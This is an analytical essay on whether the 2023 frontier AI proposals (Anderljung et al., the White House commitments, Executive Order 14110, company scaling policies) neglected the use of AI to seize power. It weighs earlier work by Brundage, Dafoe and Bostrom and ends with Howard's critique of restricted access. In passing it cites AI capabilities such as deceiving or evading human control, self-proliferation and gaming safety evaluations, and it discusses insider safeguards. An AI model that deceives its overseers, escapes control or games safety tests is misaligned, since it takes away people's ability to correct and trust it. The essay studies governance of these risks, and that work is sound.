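# Whether the 2023 frontier AI proposals neglected the use of AI to seize power

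## Two kinds of misuse and what was known before 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time, which may have capabilities dangerous to public safety. In 2023, when the models behind ChatGPT were the familiar example, governments, companies and researchers proposed ways to govern such models. The leading proposals focused on misuse by outsiders, such as a terrorist who gets help with a pathogen or a criminal gang that automates its hacking. Critics objected that the people who already control a very powerful AI system are the best placed to abuse it, and that the drafters had given them too little attention.

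That objection contains two charges. The omission charge is that the 2023 proposals omitted power concentration from the dangers they aimed to prevent. Power concentration here means a large shift of political, military or economic control to a few people or organisations who can escape the usual checks. The side-effect charge is that restricting access to AI to prevent misuse itself concentrates power.

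Either charge can be true without the other. A government could publish a plan that discusses would-be dictators at length but gives three companies sole control of the technology. The omission charge would then fail, while the side-effect charge may well hold. A plan that ignored the danger from rulers and restricted nobody would be open only to the omission charge. The charges also call for different evidence. Reading the documents mostly settles the omission charge, though it takes some judgement to decide whether a document about one danger should have covered another. Assessing the side-effect charge requires knowing who gets access once it is restricted, who decides, and whether the people with access gain anything they could use against everyone else.

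### Who misuses the model, and who can reach it

Bottom-up misuse is misuse by people outside the institutions that hold power. The typical culprit is a non-state attacker, meaning a terrorist, criminal group or lone individual acting without a government's authority. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) introduces malicious use, a category that also includes surveillance by rulers, with the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 poisoning of the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. The cult had no AI, but the fear is that an AI assistant would give the next such group the expertise it lacks.

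Top-down misuse is misuse by the people who run institutions. For example, a police force might use software to search camera footage, then arrest people before they reach a demonstration. The term also covers misuse by insiders, who have authority over a model, or privileged access to it, within the firm or government body that holds it. The most extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes a state and relies on AI in place of human supporters. The user's position, not the weapon, distinguishes top-down from bottom-up misuse, so a government that uses AI to build a pathogen is engaged in top-down misuse.

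A developer with a finished model can release open weights, which means publishing the model's numerical parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run and change it. Or it can keep the parameters and offer restricted access, either by letting only approved users reach the model's full capabilities or by offering a filtered service, such as a website that refuses questions about nerve agents. Licensing applies earlier, requiring a developer to get official permission before training or releasing certain models.

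Restricting access limits who can use a capability, and licensing can limit who may build or release one. These measures are meant to prevent bottom-up misuse. They do much less against top-down misuse, because the officials who issue the licences and the staff of the licensed firm remain in a position to misuse the technology. Customer filters do not apply when a developer uses its own model internally, before or without public release. A rule can therefore reduce the danger of bottom-up misuse without reducing the danger of top-down misuse. It could even increase the latter if those who keep access gain an advantage over rivals and watchdogs who lost it. That claim needs a separate argument, since an advantage over customers is far less than power over a country.

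### Repression and oligopoly in the 2018 literature

The worry that rulers would misuse AI predates the 2023 proposals. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) divided the dangers into threats to digital, physical and political security. The 26-author report came out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism. It defined threats to political security as those that damage a society's ability to hold truthful and free discussion and to carry out just policies legitimately. Its first example is a state that uses automated surveillance to suppress dissent. In the report's fictional illustration, a man named Avinash, fed up with corruption, rants online and orders smoke bombs and materials for a protest sign. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive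 civil disruption system" has flagged him.

Their explanation of why AI matters here is mostly about cost. Existing systems can already gather data on most citizens, but many authoritarian governments cannot afford to use it efficiently. Network analysis helps police focus their surveillance by identifying the current or likely leaders of an opposition group, and software that finds the important moments in hours of video makes that surveillance cheaper. Robots could then let a well-resourced group force more compliance on an unwilling population. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) still bases its account of mass surveillance on the fall in cost and labour, and extends the argument to authoritarian practices under any type of regime.

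Brundage and colleagues saw the danger in democracies as well as dictatorships. In a democracy the law may limit what the state can do to the flow of information, but corporations have the same technical tools. They pointed to a Facebook experiment, reported in 2014, that altered the news feeds of more than half a million users to shift the emotional content of their posts. They admitted that they were much weaker on remedies. The measures they reviewed protect public debate in democracies, and they thought that keeping authoritarian governments from making full use of AI would be even more daunting. Better AI for police work, one of their hopes against crime and terrorism, would not help restrain those governments.

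A marginal note in the paper places "corporate/state control of the technology" outside its scope, along with the centralisation of data and unequal access to AI's benefits, because the paper studies the deliberate use of AI by one party to undermine the security of another. It therefore covers a regime that uses AI to stay in power, but not the question of who ends up owning the AI. This precedent is relevant to the charge that the 2023 proposals neglected the use of AI to seize power, because it shows how authors who plainly knew about a problem could leave half of it out for ordinary reasons of scope.

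The side-effect charge has roots in the same work. Brundage and colleagues listed "central access licensing models" as a topic for research. In these models, customers use a service such as image recognition from a central provider and never see its technical details. (Licensing here means a commercial arrangement, not a government permit.) They wondered whether such a model could spread a capability widely while making malicious use harder. But they also warned against using misuse as an excuse to close off research when the real motive is competition between companies. They noted that if ordinary people get their defences from the technology giants, lock-in and the concentration of data and power will increase. They also doubted that limits on the spread of code would fully succeed, partly because well-resourced actors can steal it. If that is right, secrecy is less effective against states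 than against weaker actors, which is a problem for anyone worried about both.

In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, Dafoe (2018) named four sources of catastrophic risk. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and one of the 26. The first risk he listed was "robust totalitarianism". He wrote that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders, and leave democracies open to "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". The other three were war between great powers, AI systems whose goals do not fully match human values, and a slow erosion of values under competition. He did not list terrorists or lone attackers among the four.

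The agenda's abstract lists "an oligopolistic global market structure", meaning a market dominated by a few sellers, alongside inequality and "reinforced totalitarianism". The abstract of a talk he had given at Stanford months earlier, in January, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), also includes oligopoly, next to "reinforced authoritarianism". The agenda's research questions include when a state is likely to take control of AI research or close it off, and whether it matters how the leading developer is governed.

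One of Dafoe's scenarios comes close to the later worry about insiders. A leading laboratory realises that with a big push it could have superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months, perhaps in persuasion, cyber operations or the mapping and manipulation of social networks. Dafoe asks how the world should prepare and what advice to give the laboratory, but he does not present its leaders as the threat here. His agenda is a set of questions for people who already prioritised extreme risks. He declined to rank the topics and allowed that AI might empower democracies through better decision-making and accountability. The agenda is therefore good evidence that specialists had the idea, though it offers little evidence of how likely the outcome is.

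### The vulnerable world argument

Trying to stop every small group from doing enormous harm could itself require enormous power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this problem in detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though AI models are not the paper's main subject. The paper begins by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if an atomic bomb had needed only some glass, some metal and a battery. A real one takes several kilograms of fissile material that is very hard to produce, which he attributes to luck.

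The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot police well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal.
2. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
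3. People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

Small groups matter so much because even a tiny share of the world's population is thousands of people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, hundreds of these people could each destroy a city without coordinating. A single team could cause a catastrophe if engineering a pandemic were easy enough.

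He then considers possible responses. He argues that stopping technological development altogether is hopeless and would itself be a catastrophe, although slowing particular dangerous lines of work makes sense. Keeping the knowledge secret only delays its rediscovery. Restricting materials works for some threats, but not when the ingredients are already widely available, and deterrence does not work on people who are willing to die.

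Changing people's motives reduces the risk only slightly. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to bring civilisation down, and Bostrom treats several orders of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual, meaning the number of people with destructive motives, shifts it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, this removes between 0.3/3 and 0.3/6 of the risk, or roughly 10 to 5 per cent, which is in line with Bostrom's figures.

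That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. The policing could look like his "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. He estimated that monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance is needed because the pandemic could start in a single state that refused to watch its citizens.

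Bostrom acknowledges that such means could serve tyranny. Better social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. If a pernicious ideology or interest group ever captured a world government, political progress might end, because the incumbents would never have to allow an alternative. A black ball might also come with only days or hours of warning, so the surveillance system would have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is a risk even if the builders never intend to activate it. As a safeguard, he suggests a design in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates, and each decision-maker sees only the information he or she legitimately needs. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

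He replies that a careful project started in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a cruder one started in a panic. Even if the project raised the risk on balance, he thinks the protection might justify accepting it.

Two other points in Bostrom's paper bear on the side-effect charge. First, preventive policing is aimed at individuals and small groups. Bostrom puts dangers from powerful states, such as a technology that rewards whoever strikes first, in a separate category, and there he finds it about as plausible that stronger domestic surveillance would make things worse as that it would help. Second, the hypothesis alone does not require a legitimate global authority, since one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everybody else would be enough. Bostrom does not endorse this outcome. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, says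 little about the downsides because he takes them to be well known, and gives no overall verdict. But his reasoning begins with a fear of small groups and arrives at a very large concentration of power.

This argument does not automatically carry over to AI models. In the paper, AI is mainly the software that carries out surveillance, though it also appears in a list of technologies that might tempt states to strike first. An AI model is an "easy nuke" only if access to it brings mass destruction within a small group's reach, which is an empirical question about particular models. For more limited dangers, Bostrom recommends narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, or having a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order so that customers never own a DNA synthesis machine.

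### Access at arm's length

A close version of that last suggestion entered AI policy as structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers stop releasing AI systems openly and instead let people use them through controlled, arm's-length interactions. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from being widely available while preserving access to the ones that people can use safely. This is far milder than a panopticon because it monitors only the use of one kind of tool.

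Under this arrangement, the developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Users who run the software on their own machines can try to strip out the safeguards, so Shevlane prefers cloud services, which keep the model on the provider's computers.

The case for guarding against bottom-up misuse is good, and it does not depend on any grand hypothesis about civilisation. But the greater scope for controlling use, which Shevlane presents as an advantage of the cloud, also transfers power to the developer. The developer decides what counts as misuse and who gets an exception, and it keeps the unrestricted model for itself. These controls restrict users, but not what the developer's own staff, or a government with influence over the developer, may do with the system. Shevlane did say that the "wider institutional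 framework" had much room for development, and rules about the developer's own conduct would have to come from that framework.

Whether this concentrates power in the sense that matters depends on what the model can do and how many developers have one like it. If ten competing firms offer access to a modest chatbot, a refusal from one of them is an inconvenience. The first complaint to follow was about research. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) welcomed structured access as a way for academics and other outsiders to examine industry's models, and considered how to keep such programmes from entrenching existing inequalities among researchers. It proposed a standard procedure for granting access across different AI systems, possibly set in the United States by the NAIRR, the national programme for sharing AI research resources. This concern is much smaller than a seizure of power,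 but it is relevant to that risk because outside researchers are among the people who might notice an abuse.

The two 2018 reports, Bostrom's paper and Shevlane's case for structured access were all in print before 2023, and they came from a small circle. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use. Dafoe thanked Amodei and Bostrom in his agenda. Anyone from that circle who drafted a proposal in 2023 and left out power concentration had very probably met the idea, so the omission is better explained by a choice of scope or emphasis than by ignorance. A legislator's aide or a civil servant new to the subject might well have read none of this work. A narrow scope can also be defensible if the omitted danger is less urgent or somebody else is dealing with it.

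## What the 2023 proposals counted as a danger

Most of the documents accused of neglecting the use of AI to seize power came out between May and December 2023, and anyone can check the charge against them. The charge is easy to judge when a document never mentions power concentration or sets out to prevent it. Searching for the word "power" is not enough to settle the harder case, in which a document mentions power concentration only as a possible unintended effect of the rules it proposes. Such a document acknowledges the problem but does not include it among the dangers that justify regulation.

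### The capabilities on the lists

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made the most detailed case for regulating these models. The 24 authors came from AI developers (among them Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft), universities, think tanks and a law firm, and a note warns that not every author endorses every claim. They wrote about foundation models, which are general models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and gave four examples of capabilities that could make one dangerous enough to count as frontier AI:

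- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation, tailored to each person, with minimal instruction from the user;
- offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm;
- evading human control through deception and obfuscation.

The paper calls these examples "just a few salient possibilities". Its general description of the harm is wider and covers the disruption of key societal functions on a global scale as well as physical harm. A coup in a large country might well qualify. But only the disinformation example involves politics, and it concerns propagandists who get hold of a model.

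The argument for regulation rests on three problems. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it is releasing. Second, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, because users keep finding ways around them. Third, capabilities spread. A leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create in 2023 but far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. When Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week. In March, a Stanford group spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT from LLaMA and sample outputs of an OpenAI model, though later research suggested that this method does not match the larger model. In all three problems, most of the danger comes after people outside the developer have access to the model.

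Two months earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, and separately for the propensity to use them harmfully. It gave a longer list of nine capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (its ability to escape and run copies of itself).

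Shevlane and his co-authors listed political strategy and defined it as the social modelling and planning that an actor needs "to gain and exercise political influence" in situations with many actors and a rich social context. They did not say who the actor is, so it could be a foreign agent, a misaligned AI system or a president. They suggested high scores in forecasting competitions about world affairs or political negotiations as a sign of the capability, but such scores are a rather indirect measure of someone's ability to take over a country.

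The official lists omitted political strategy. In July the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven leading AI companies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out what the companies promised to examine in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. The list covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

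President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October, used a shorter list to define the "dual-use foundation models" whose developers had to report to the government. Its three examples were lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. Anderljung and colleagues had given the same examples, along with disinformation, and the order's wording of the last one is close to theirs. The order also set its interim reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training computation, a figure they had suggested as one simple option. The order's drafters had probably read the paper, although the resemblance doesn't prove it.

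The British government took a broader view in *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper it published in October before its summit at Bletchley Park. Besides misuse and loss of control, the paper covered societal harms and raised the possibility that a few firms would dominate the market. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed to in November, was much narrower. The signatories were concerned about intentional misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added disinformation as a risk that frontier AI might amplify.

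Two companies wrote their own rules. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September, tied safety measures to levels of capability. It aimed to prevent catastrophes caused by misuse, with biological weapons as a leading example, and by models acting autonomously in ways people cannot control. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Persuasion comes closest to covering the seizure of power. A model at the highest level of that category could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest, and OpenAI noted that it would be a powerful tool for controlling states and interfering with democracy.

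### Who the drafters imagined using the model

A capability such as hacking is dangerous no matter who uses it, so the capabilities a proposal lists only partly show whether it neglected the use of AI to seize power. That also depends on whom the drafters expected to do the harm.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic, sorted the risks of AI by time for the Senate. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction. Long-term risks came from autonomous systems that people might fail to control. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the medium term, when AI would "greatly widen the set of people who can wreak havoc".

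Amodei's evidence was a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts asked whether AI systems could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon that a person cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The systems of mid-2023 could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". The rest of the warning was extrapolation. Amodei suggested measuring the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing 2 to 5 times a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year, so the product was growing between about 6 and 20 times a year. This growth makes it plausible that models would improve a great deal in three years, but it is not enough to predict which step in weapon-making they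 would master, or when.

The testimony describes the people who might misuse AI as "bad actors", who might build their own, steal it from a company's servers or repurpose an open-source model. Governments appear mainly as each other's rivals. Amodei noted that rapid progress in science could change the balance of power between nations, and said the United States should secure its supply chain and keep its lead. He did not discuss what an American government or company might do with that lead at home.

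Anderljung and colleagues were a little more explicit about states. They named criminals, terrorists and adversary nations as downstream users who are harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries, and they expected well-resourced adversaries to try to steal models. In their account, a foreign government can therefore be an offender, while the regulator's own government is the solution.

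The proposals also covered insiders, but mostly as a security problem. In the July commitments, the companies promised to treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property, limit access to staff whose jobs require it, and run a programme for detecting insider threats. These measures are meant to protect the company from employees who might leak or steal the model. Shevlane and colleagues listed staff and contractors as possible threats, alongside users, nation states and the model itself. They suggested requiring two people to authorise any change to the systems that develop and serve a model, and keeping a record of all changes that auditors can check. This would make it harder for a lone engineer to tamper with a model in secret, but would do much less if the chief executive ordered the change and two engineers approved it. Anthropic's policy recognised misuse by "compromised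 or malicious" internal users, which also suggests a rogue employee rather than the leadership.

Developers in these proposals can be dishonest, greedy or reckless, but they do not use the models themselves to gain power. Shevlane and colleagues worried that developers might train models to pass safety tests without making them safe, and compared this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues imagined a company that keeps releasing models useful to cybercriminals, ignores repeated instructions from a regulator and causes billions of dollars of damage. They thought the regulator could keep such a company out of the market or impose even harsher penalties.

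The treatment of internal use fits this pattern. In the July commitments, companies promised red-teaming for "all major public releases" of new models more powerful than the existing frontier, so the promise did not cover a model that a company kept for itself. But Anderljung and colleagues noted that developers often use models internally before wide release and may never release some of them, and this was one of their reasons for considering licences for development as well as deployment. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that even internal deployments, notably as coding assistants for AI researchers, could require safety tests first. In both cases, though, the concern was what the model might do or who might steal it, and neither proposal would have required a company to account for its own aims in using the model.

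### Power as a side effect of regulation

In discussing enforcement, Anderljung and colleagues warned that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and said its designers should actively combat this. They wanted requirements that new entrants could bear, with subsidies for smaller organisations if necessary. They gave this warning although they thought licensing, the strictest measure they considered, was appropriate only for the highest-risk AI activities, where other approaches looked inadequate. Licensing the systems of 2023, they said, might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

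Section 5, on uncertainties and limitations, goes further. It sets out four ways in which the proposed regime could do harm.

The first is a reduction in beneficial innovation, and the other three are about power. A licensing regime could centralise power with the companies licensed to develop the most capable systems. The suggested remedies were powers to intervene against abuses of market dominance, and government support for widespread access to low-risk, high-benefit AI systems. These address the problem of a monopolist who overcharges, but help less against a company whose advantage lies in a high-risk system, because the public would not get access to it.

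The next danger is abuse of government powers. According to the paper, regulation transfers power from private actors to governments "who are accountable to the public", but narrow political interests and corrupt or authoritarian regimes could abuse the power to constrain AI development. The paper offered no ready remedy and left open where the regulatory authority should sit, what checks and balances it needs, how little power it could work with, and what international dialogue could establish norms.

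The last danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to bend the rules in its own favour. This is a serious risk in AI because the regulator needs expertise that private companies hold. The paper suggests conventional, sensible safeguards: consulting academics and civil society, relying on independent experts, rotating roles within the agency, and making former regulators wait before they take jobs with the companies they supervised.

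These passages rule out the crudest version of the omission charge, that the authors never thought about power. They thanked the AI researcher Jeremy Howard for feedback, and that same month he published a long reply arguing that such rules would concentrate power disastrously. The authors revised the paper after July, however, so the current section 5 may differ from the July text and is better evidence of their settled view than of their first draft.

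A narrower version of the charge still holds. The three dangers all arise from regulation, but a company or a ruler could misuse a powerful model whether or not a licensing regime existed. The proposed standards for developers don't solve this problem. They sort models by assessed risk, and a developer should not deploy a model that poses severe risks nobody can confidently mitigate. The developer should protect such a model from theft, consider deleting it, and experiment further only with great caution and in consultation with independent experts, possibly with a regulator's approval. Unless the company deletes the model, it could still abuse it, and the main safeguards are its own caution and whatever the regulator adds.

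### The documents that named the danger

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The promise specifies no mechanism or test, but it treats power concentration as a harm to avoid in its own right. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework* had tests and thresholds but no category for the concentration of power; the closest was persuasion.

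The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of the technology industry, made concentration of power its main subject in April 2023. *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* argued that a few large companies hold the data and computing power on which AI depends, and that this gives them both economic and political power. It called for the use of competition law and firm limits on the companies' conduct. The report clearly treated concentrated power as a danger to prevent, but a different danger from a coup. Its concern was corporations that already dominated markets and lobbied governments, and it did not depend on future models having extraordinary capabilities.

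"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", published by Hendrycks and colleagues in June, best connects the two worries. Its section "Concentration of Power" introduces the contrast between top-down and bottom-up misuse. It argues that governments trying to prevent terrorism by individuals and groups might pursue intense surveillance and try to keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority. This could become an overcorrection and lead to a totalitarian regime that AI then helps to entrench.

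They gave several reasons why AI might make such a regime possible. Surveillance, persuasion and autonomous weapons could let small groups lock in their control. Totalitarian governments have usually needed millions of citizens to serve as willing functionaries, but software that collects and acts on information would let far fewer people do the work. Dictatorships have also been vulnerable when the dictator dies, but an AI system is hard to "kill", so it could give the leadership continuity. Companies might use powerful AI to manipulate customers and drown out citizens in politics. A regime that cannot fall would also preserve its moral mistakes, including any that nobody has yet recognised.

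These are sketches of mechanisms, with no estimate of how likely any of them is. But they show that a widely circulated overview from mid-2023 described both halves of the problem, including the side-effect charge.

Hendrycks and colleagues named the danger but offered few remedies for it. They said that avoiding both kinds of misuse requires a balance in who gets access to AI and in governments' surveillance powers, but most of their measures address bottom-up misuse. They recommended biosecurity, access through controlled cloud services with checks on customers' identities, limits on computing hardware, proof of minimal risk before a developer publishes a model, and better detection of misuse. They also recommended legal liability for developers, which would constrain companies but hardly a government that controls the courts. Their protections against top-down misuse appear mostly in a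 closing description of an ideal world, where a democratically accountable body controls the most dangerous systems and monitoring stays at the minimum needed. They did not explain how to reach that world.

Shevlane and colleagues called a risk extreme if it could cause tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. One of their examples of disruption is "the widespread disempowerment of publics, governments, and other human-led organisations", so power concentration is close to an outcome they wanted to prevent. But their source for this outcome was Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher whose work concerned AI systems that seek power for themselves, so they may have been thinking more of AI systems taking power than of people using AI to take it. They also warned of a possible side effect of their own proposal,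 that publishing test results could encourage investment in methods for the "digital oppression of citizens".

"Absent" in the table's last column means that a document does not list concentration of power among the dangers. Its rules might still affect how concentrated power becomes.

| Document | Capabilities or harms named | Who misuses the model | Developer or government as offender | Power concentration |
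|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now (April) | Control of data and computing power | Large technology companies | Yes, mainly companies | Danger to prevent |
| Shevlane and colleagues (May) | Nine, including cyber-offence, weapons, persuasion and political strategy | Malicious users, insiders, hostile states; the model itself | Developers may cheat on tests; states may attack | Disempowerment is an outcome to prevent, with no human culprit named; repression is a side effect |
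| Hendrycks and colleagues (June) | Bioweapons, rogue AI agents, persuasion, surveillance | Terrorists, individuals, governments, companies | Yes, both | Danger to prevent, and side effect of restricting access |
| Anderljung and colleagues (July) | Weapons, disinformation, cyberattack, evasion of control | Criminals, terrorists, adversary governments | Developers as reckless; foreign states; regulators who abuse their powers | Side effect |
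| White House commitments (July) | Weapons, cyberattack, tool use, self-replication, bias | Outside users; insiders who leak or steal | Not as a deliberate misuser | Absent |
| Amodei (July) | Biology first; also cyber, chemical and nuclear; loss of control | "Bad actors", including thieves | Foreign adversaries only | Absent, apart from the balance between nations |
| Anthropic's policy (September) | Weapons misuse, autonomous models | Outside users, thieves, malicious insiders | Rogue staff, not leaders | Absent |
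| Executive Order 14110 (October) | Weapons, cyberattack, evasion of control | Non-experts and attackers | Separate sections govern federal use of AI | Absent from the definition of dangerous models; market concentration is a danger under competition policy |
| UK discussion paper (October) | Weapons, cyberattack, disinformation, loss of control, societal harms | Mostly malicious outsiders | Limited attention | Market concentration named as a risk |
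| Bletchley Declaration (November) | Cyber, biotechnology, disinformation, control | Unspecified deliberate misusers | Not named | Absent |
| OpenAI's framework (December) | Cyber, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Malicious users, including states | Not named as a seizer of power | Partly present, as political control through persuasion |

On this evidence, the charge of omission is right about the July commitments, Amodei's testimony, Anthropic's policy and the Bletchley Declaration. It is wrong about AI Now and Hendrycks and colleagues, whom the critics did not have in mind. It also holds for Anderljung and colleagues, except that they discussed power as a drawback of their own remedy.

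A critic's verdict on Executive Order 14110 depends heavily on which part they read. Its rules for frontier models did not address the danger from rulers or insiders, but other sections dealt with civil rights, federal agencies' use of AI and dominant firms' control over key inputs. The administration therefore did regard abuses by governments and companies as problems, but it treated them as matters of civil rights and competition and did not ask whether a frontier model might make either kind of abuse catastrophic.

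### Why outsiders came first

The drafters gave reasons for their emphasis, and most of these are respectable.

One criterion was that the danger should be testable. Shevlane and colleagues left out "structural risks", which depend especially heavily on how an AI system interacts with larger social, political and economic forces, because examining a model reveals less about them. A coup is also hard to assess this way. A tester can ask a model for help with a pathogen and grade the answer, but the chance that a general seizes a country depends on the general, the army and the courts. Still, Shevlane and colleagues' list of capabilities to test includes several that a usurper would want, such as persuasion, cyber-offence and political strategy. The limit on testing explains why they did not try to estimate the risk of a coup, but not why nobody made a high score on those tests a reason to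 constrain the developer's leaders as well as its customers.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate only the development of models that could cause harms so serious that remedies after the event would be insufficient. For example, a fine would not stop a pandemic that had already started. This is a good argument for acting early, and it applies at least as well to the seizure of power, because someone who has taken over a state can dismiss the judges who would have imposed the remedy. By their own criterion, the seizure of power belonged on the list of dangers, unless they thought it too unlikely or remote to include.

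Amodei put misuse of biology, cyber systems and radiological materials at the top of the testing programme because of "the mix of imminence and severity of threat". He also thought that long-term risks were too abstract for direct policy and that dealing with nearer ones would serve as practice. This ranking was reasonable in mid-2023, when chatbots were already answering questions about biology but no model could have replaced an army or a civil service. But the biological threat was itself forecast for two or three years later. Ranking the seizure of power below it required a forecast for that too, which Amodei did not offer.

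Another reason is the number of potential attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that fifteen countries are known to have had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, but thought that non-state actors may now be the greater risk. They cited an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argued that the chance of a catastrophe is proportional to that number, and that AI assistants could raise it by orders of magnitude.

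Bostrom's guess about human destructiveness illustrates this. Suppose one person in a million would destroy civilisation if able to, and that skill is unrelated to motive. A group of 30,000 people with the skill would then contain 0.03 such people on average, so probably none. If AI raises the group to three million, it would contain three on average. The real figures are unknown, and people who train for years in a laboratory may differ from the rest of the population. But the arithmetic explains why someone worried about pandemics would put the spread of capability first. Top-down misuse does not depend on many people having the capability, because one ruler with the right system is enough.

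Scope also affected which dangers the proposals counted. Anderljung and colleagues described their proposal as one piece of a broader set of policies. They noted that many existing and proposed rules already addressed AI in particular settings, such as law enforcement, and they aimed at severe risks that those rules would not cover. They may have expected others to deal with abuses by the police. That division of labour makes sense for a camera system bought by a city, but less so for a general-purpose model that a ministry can put to any use, because the rules for each setting may not cover the person who controls the model itself.

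Other explanations are inference, because the authors did not state them. The paper on model evaluation had 21 authors, 13 of whom worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and people seldom suggest that their own employer might seize power. Amodei was addressing senators whose help he wanted. The signatories at Bletchley included China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and they would probably not all have signed a declaration that accused governments of using AI to entrench themselves. Terrorism is also easier for 24 authors or 28 countries to agree on, because almost everyone condemns it. None of these explanations requires bad faith. The academics and think-tank researchers who signed the same papers had less reason to protect the companies but accepted the same emphasis, which suggests that the stated reasons persuaded many of them.

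## The 2023 dispute over restricted access

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a similar request soon afterwards, according to Brookings, a Washington research institute which itself considered licensing insufficient. Over the next six months, critics complained that licensing would fail to keep dangerous models out of circulation and also that it would keep the best models with a few companies, two objections that are hard to reconcile.

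### Howard's argument

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), an essay dated 10 July, made the fullest case that restricted access leads to concentrated power. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, had seen early versions of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and he began the essay as a review to find out how their proposal could go wrong. Yo Shavit, one of the paper's co-authors, helped him strengthen the critique.

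The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, just as nobody can make a computer that is useless for blackmail. A developer who has to guarantee safety can therefore offer the public only a narrow, filtered service.
2. People with the full model can do far more than users of the service, and their advantage grows because they can use the model to build a better one.
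3. Licensing protects this advantage. A newcomer needs permission to build anything as good, and the incumbents may capture the board that grants permission.
4. People who want power will try to get a full model. Some will steal one or pay to train their own, and others will seek powerful posts in the companies that hold the models or the government departments that supervise them.

Howard concluded that the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state. He thought this imbalance of power could not last and that history suggested it would end in violence or subjugation.

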